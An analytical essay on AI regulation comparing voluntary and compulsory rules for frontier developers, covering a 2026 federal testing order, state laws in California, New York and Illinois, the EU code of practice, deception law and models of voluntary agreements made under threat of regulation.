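Who wrote a rule, whether it is compulsory, who checks compliance and whether breaking it carries a penalty are largely separate questions. A private association writes the American electrical code, and states and cities make it compulsory by adopting it into law. A government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote a framework for managing AI risks that companies may generally ignore. METR checks Anthropic's work from inside the company, although no law requires it to be there. California compels developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't make them hire an outside auditor. A company may refuse to sign a contract but can be sued for breaking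 one it has signed. The administration's AI task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents but didn't name a penalty.

| Rule | Who wrote it? | Who may decline it? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework (order of June 2026) | Federal agencies, working with developers | Any developer | The NSA and other agencies | No penalty in the order; possibly lost contracts or early access |
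| California's SB 53 | Legislators wrote the duties; each developer writes its own framework | No large frontier developer | State officials and readers, mostly from the developer's reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, though officials may add rules | No large frontier developer | State officials and readers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as in California | No large frontier developer | An outside auditor every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
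| EU code of practice | Independent experts, under the EU's AI Act | Any developer, but not the duties behind the code | The European Commission | Large fines for breaching the duties |
| A developer's public promise | The developer | The developer, before it promises | Customers, journalists and consumer-protection officials | Possibly a case for deception |

### The executive order of June 2026

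President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Lennett reports that Trump had shelved a nearly identical draft in May after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The final order cut this period to 30 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose whether to give the government early access and whether to work with it to select trusted partners. The order states that its section on these models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing one.

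This disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section to create a licence. A later section preserves any authority that other laws already give federal agencies. That includes export controls, which the government used against Claude Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. So a model's release can be subject to compulsory controls even if the testing framework is voluntary.

A developer may also lose something by staying out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalties in the order for staying out, but expect that a company that does so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming a trusted partner. On the usual baseline, a company that doesn't become a trusted partner is roughly where it was before, because the scheme is new,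 but one that loses a contract it would otherwise have won is worse off.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a slower kind of pressure, in which voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become "de facto standards of care". If someone sues a developer for negligence, a court will ask what a reasonable company would have done. If every rival gave the government 30 days with its models and this developer gave none, the plaintiff could argue that the developer was careless. The voluntary framework would then have a legal consequence that no legislature voted for. This is worse because the test is secret, so a developer may not know whether its model is covered unless it asks.

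### State laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn developers' years of voluntary commitments into duties that the state can enforce, and estimates that it covers five to eight companies. Anthropic endorsed the final version and noted that the company already did most of what the law requires.

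The strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that includes its risk assessment results. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

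New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows much the same design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists the remaining differences from California. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, requires large developers to file ownership information, and lets officials write further rules. This rulemaking power could matter most, because officials could use it to write some of what California leaves developers to write themselves.

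Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws versions of a single template. But Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

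Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a text from before the governor signed it, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any important deviations. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

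The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. It doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a weak framework can get an excellent audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill in June, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would also have had licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks.

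The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Lawsuits or damage to its reputation could cost it far more.

### The European code of practice

The European Union uses a voluntary document to help developers meet a compulsory duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue,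 that is up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act describes these duties in general terms. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to carry them out. Under its safety chapter, developers write a framework, state which risks they will accept, and give the Commission a report on each model. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means.

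A developer may choose not to sign the code, but it must still meet its duty under the Act, just as a taxpayer who sends in her own accounts instead of a standard form must still pay the tax. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and that companies that have not signed may have to answer more questions. The code remains voluntary as long as those companies get only the scrutiny that the Act would have required anyway. If officials questioned a company more harshly to punish it for not signing, the code would no longer be optional in practice.

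Some American legislators have considered accepting adherence to the European code as compliance with their own laws. One bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as having met a duty to write a safety protocol if it had a similar protocol and agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements. An agreement with a US federal agency could also count. Under the bill, a developer could use its signature on the voluntary European code to show that it had met a legal duty in Illinois.

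### Broken promises and the law on deception

A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a developer told customers that outsiders tested every model before release, then released one without outside testing, the FTC could argue that the developer had deceived them.

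The FTC's powers are weaker than its biggest cases suggest. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order it had accepted in 2012 over earlier privacy claims. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, and large penalties come if the company disobeys it.

Consumer law is also rather poorly suited to safety promises. A business that buys a model to write software may not care whether the developer promised to pause at a certain level of danger, so breaking that promise may not have affected its choice. The people an epidemic could kill would have cared most, but they may never have bought anything from the company. The state laws are better suited. The Illinois text, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they misled a customer, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

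A developer can avoid most of this by promising less. Nobody can easily prove that a company broke the White House Accord, because its signatories wrote mainly about what they "should" do. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Laws against deception therefore help the public rely on what developers say today, but don't require developers to keep saying it.

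### Promises under threat of a law

Companies make many voluntary promises to avoid something worse. Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled this in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* for polluters that negotiate with a regulator while a law is possible.

Suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing, and would cost a developer $100 million and prevent $200 million in harm to the public. The developer's expected loss is $40 million, and the public's expected benefit is $80 million. The developer gains by accepting any voluntary measure that costs less than $40 million and averts the law. If such a measure costs $30 million and prevents $90 million in harm, the developer and the public are each better off by $10 million.

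| Chance that the law passes | Most the developer would pay to avert it | Least harm a deal must prevent to match the chance of a law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 40% | $40 million | $80 million |
| 70% | $70 million | $140 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $200 million |

Segerson and Miceli find that with a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement can, but may not, reach the level of protection that is best for society. In their model, supporters and opponents of a voluntary deal can both be right about it, because the $30 million measure is better than a 40% chance of the law but much worse than the law itself.

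Agreements are harder to reach with several companies. Suppose four developers face the same possible law, and a voluntary programme will avert it if at least three of them join. Joining costs each developer $30 million. Each would prefer to stay out while the other three join, because it would then avoid both the cost and the law. If more than one stays out, the programme fails. The government could instead insist that all four join. A developer that refused would then save $30 million but revive the threat of the law, at an expected loss to itself of $40 million, so it would be better off joining. But a single company's refusal would then be enough to make the programme fail.

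Evidence from pollution control broadly supports the view that the threat of regulation matters. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) reviews research on such threats and cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

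Such a promise lasts only as long as the threat of the law does. If an election cut the chance of the law from 40% to 10%, the developer would be spending $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. Unless it also cared enough about safety, it would have good reason to stop. Legislators who drop a bill because companies have promised to behave may remove the companies' main reason for keeping their promises. They could reduce this problem by passing a law that takes effect only if the companies break those promises.

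It would be odd to call all these promises coerced. A legislature has the authority to pass safety laws, and companies have no right to be free of them, so on the moral baseline a warning that a law may be coming doesn't wrong anyone. An official who demands the same promise, perhaps in identical words, in return for approving an unrelated merger is using a power the law gave her for another purpose, which is much closer to a threat.

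### The case for enforced self-regulation

Some people think that neither voluntary promises nor government rules are the best choice. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the case for enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), building on Braithwaite's earlier work. Under their proposal:

1. Each company writes rules for the risks of its own business.
2. A regulator approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. Outside groups can comment.
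3. Compliance staff inside the company, with some independence from its managers, check whether it follows the rules. They have to tell the regulator if managers overrule them.
4. The regulator checks that these staff do their job, and the state can punish the company for breaking its own rules.

Like a voluntary standard, a developer's own rules can change as quickly as its models. The developer can also write detailed rules for its own systems, whereas a general law would have to use broad terms such as "reasonable" precautions. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, and a company can hardly complain that a rule it wrote is impractical.

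The proposal also suits developers who care about safety, because the law gives each some assurance that its rivals will keep their rules too. Anthropic would have had less reason to withdraw its promise to pause if the law had held every developer to a similar promise.

The obvious objection is that companies will write weak rules, because a law that punishes broken promises without requiring good ones makes strict promises risky. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that raises a beginner's chance of making a dangerous virus by more than 5 percentage points. Another promises to take "appropriate measures". Both find an increase of 8 points and release their models. The first has broken its rules and owes a fine, while the second probably owes nothing. Next year, the first developer's lawyers will advise it to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

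Ayres and Braithwaite address this by having a regulator approve the company's rules, which the three state laws don't require. The Illinois text lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no limit on risk. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law therefore wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping a promise to pause, and it would have required little more explanation than the company gave.

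Legislators could add a minimum standard instead of requiring approval. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill, would require a large developer to write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also forbid the developer to use or release a model that posed such a risk. The developer that promised "appropriate measures" could then break the law through its plan as well as its model. Courts would still have much to decide about what counts as "unreasonable", and they would have to rely on the imperfect tests that exist.

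Approval brings back some of the problems of licensing, such as favouritism and delay. But the regulator would review a developer's rules perhaps once a year, rather than reviewing each model, so a slow decision needn't hold up every release. Enforced self-regulation with approval is therefore stricter than California's law but considerably milder than licensing.

### Whether a developer may decline and release anyway

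A rule might still count as voluntary if a developer can decline it and lawfully release its model anyway, and as compulsory if not. This test has the advantage of not requiring anyone to settle what developers have a right to do, or whether a particular company acted from fear or conscience.

Most rules can be clearly sorted by whether a developer may decline to follow them and still lawfully release its model. A developer that ignores the federal testing framework can still do so, but one that ignores California's duty to publish a report breaks the law by releasing its model. By the same test, the European code is voluntary and the duties behind it are compulsory. For a rule about internal use, the test is whether the developer may decline and lawfully go on using the model.

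Voluntary and compulsory rules can be told apart only by looking at one action at a time. California's SB 53 bars a large developer from releasing a model without publishing its risk assessments, but allows the release of a model that those assessments describe as dangerous if the developer's own framework permits it. The law therefore makes disclosure compulsory and leaves the developer largely free to decide how much risk to accept. People who call it a mandatory safety law and people who call it self-regulation may be thinking of different parts of it. Similarly, under OpenAI's June proposal, the government would have to test the most capable models, but the developer could reject its advice.

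Whether a law requires something doesn't determine how much pressure a developer is under to do it. The Illinois text forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily pay. Another developer might lose $500 million in federal contracts for declining a test that no law requires. The second developer is legally free to refuse, but it is under far more pressure than the first.

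Voluntary and compulsory rules are harder to tell apart when officials have other powers over the release. Suppose a developer declines a voluntary test and lawfully releases its model, and an agency blocks the model a few days later. The test was still voluntary if officials acted on separate evidence of danger, but if they acted because the developer had declined, it was compulsory in practice, whatever the order said. Outsiders can tell which happened only if the agency publishes its reasons, which the government didn't do for Fable 5.

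A developer that loses a contract after declining a voluntary test may have no decision to appeal, and may never find out whether the refusal was the cause. People who distrust officials therefore have some reason to prefer a mandatory rule with clear limits to a voluntary one.
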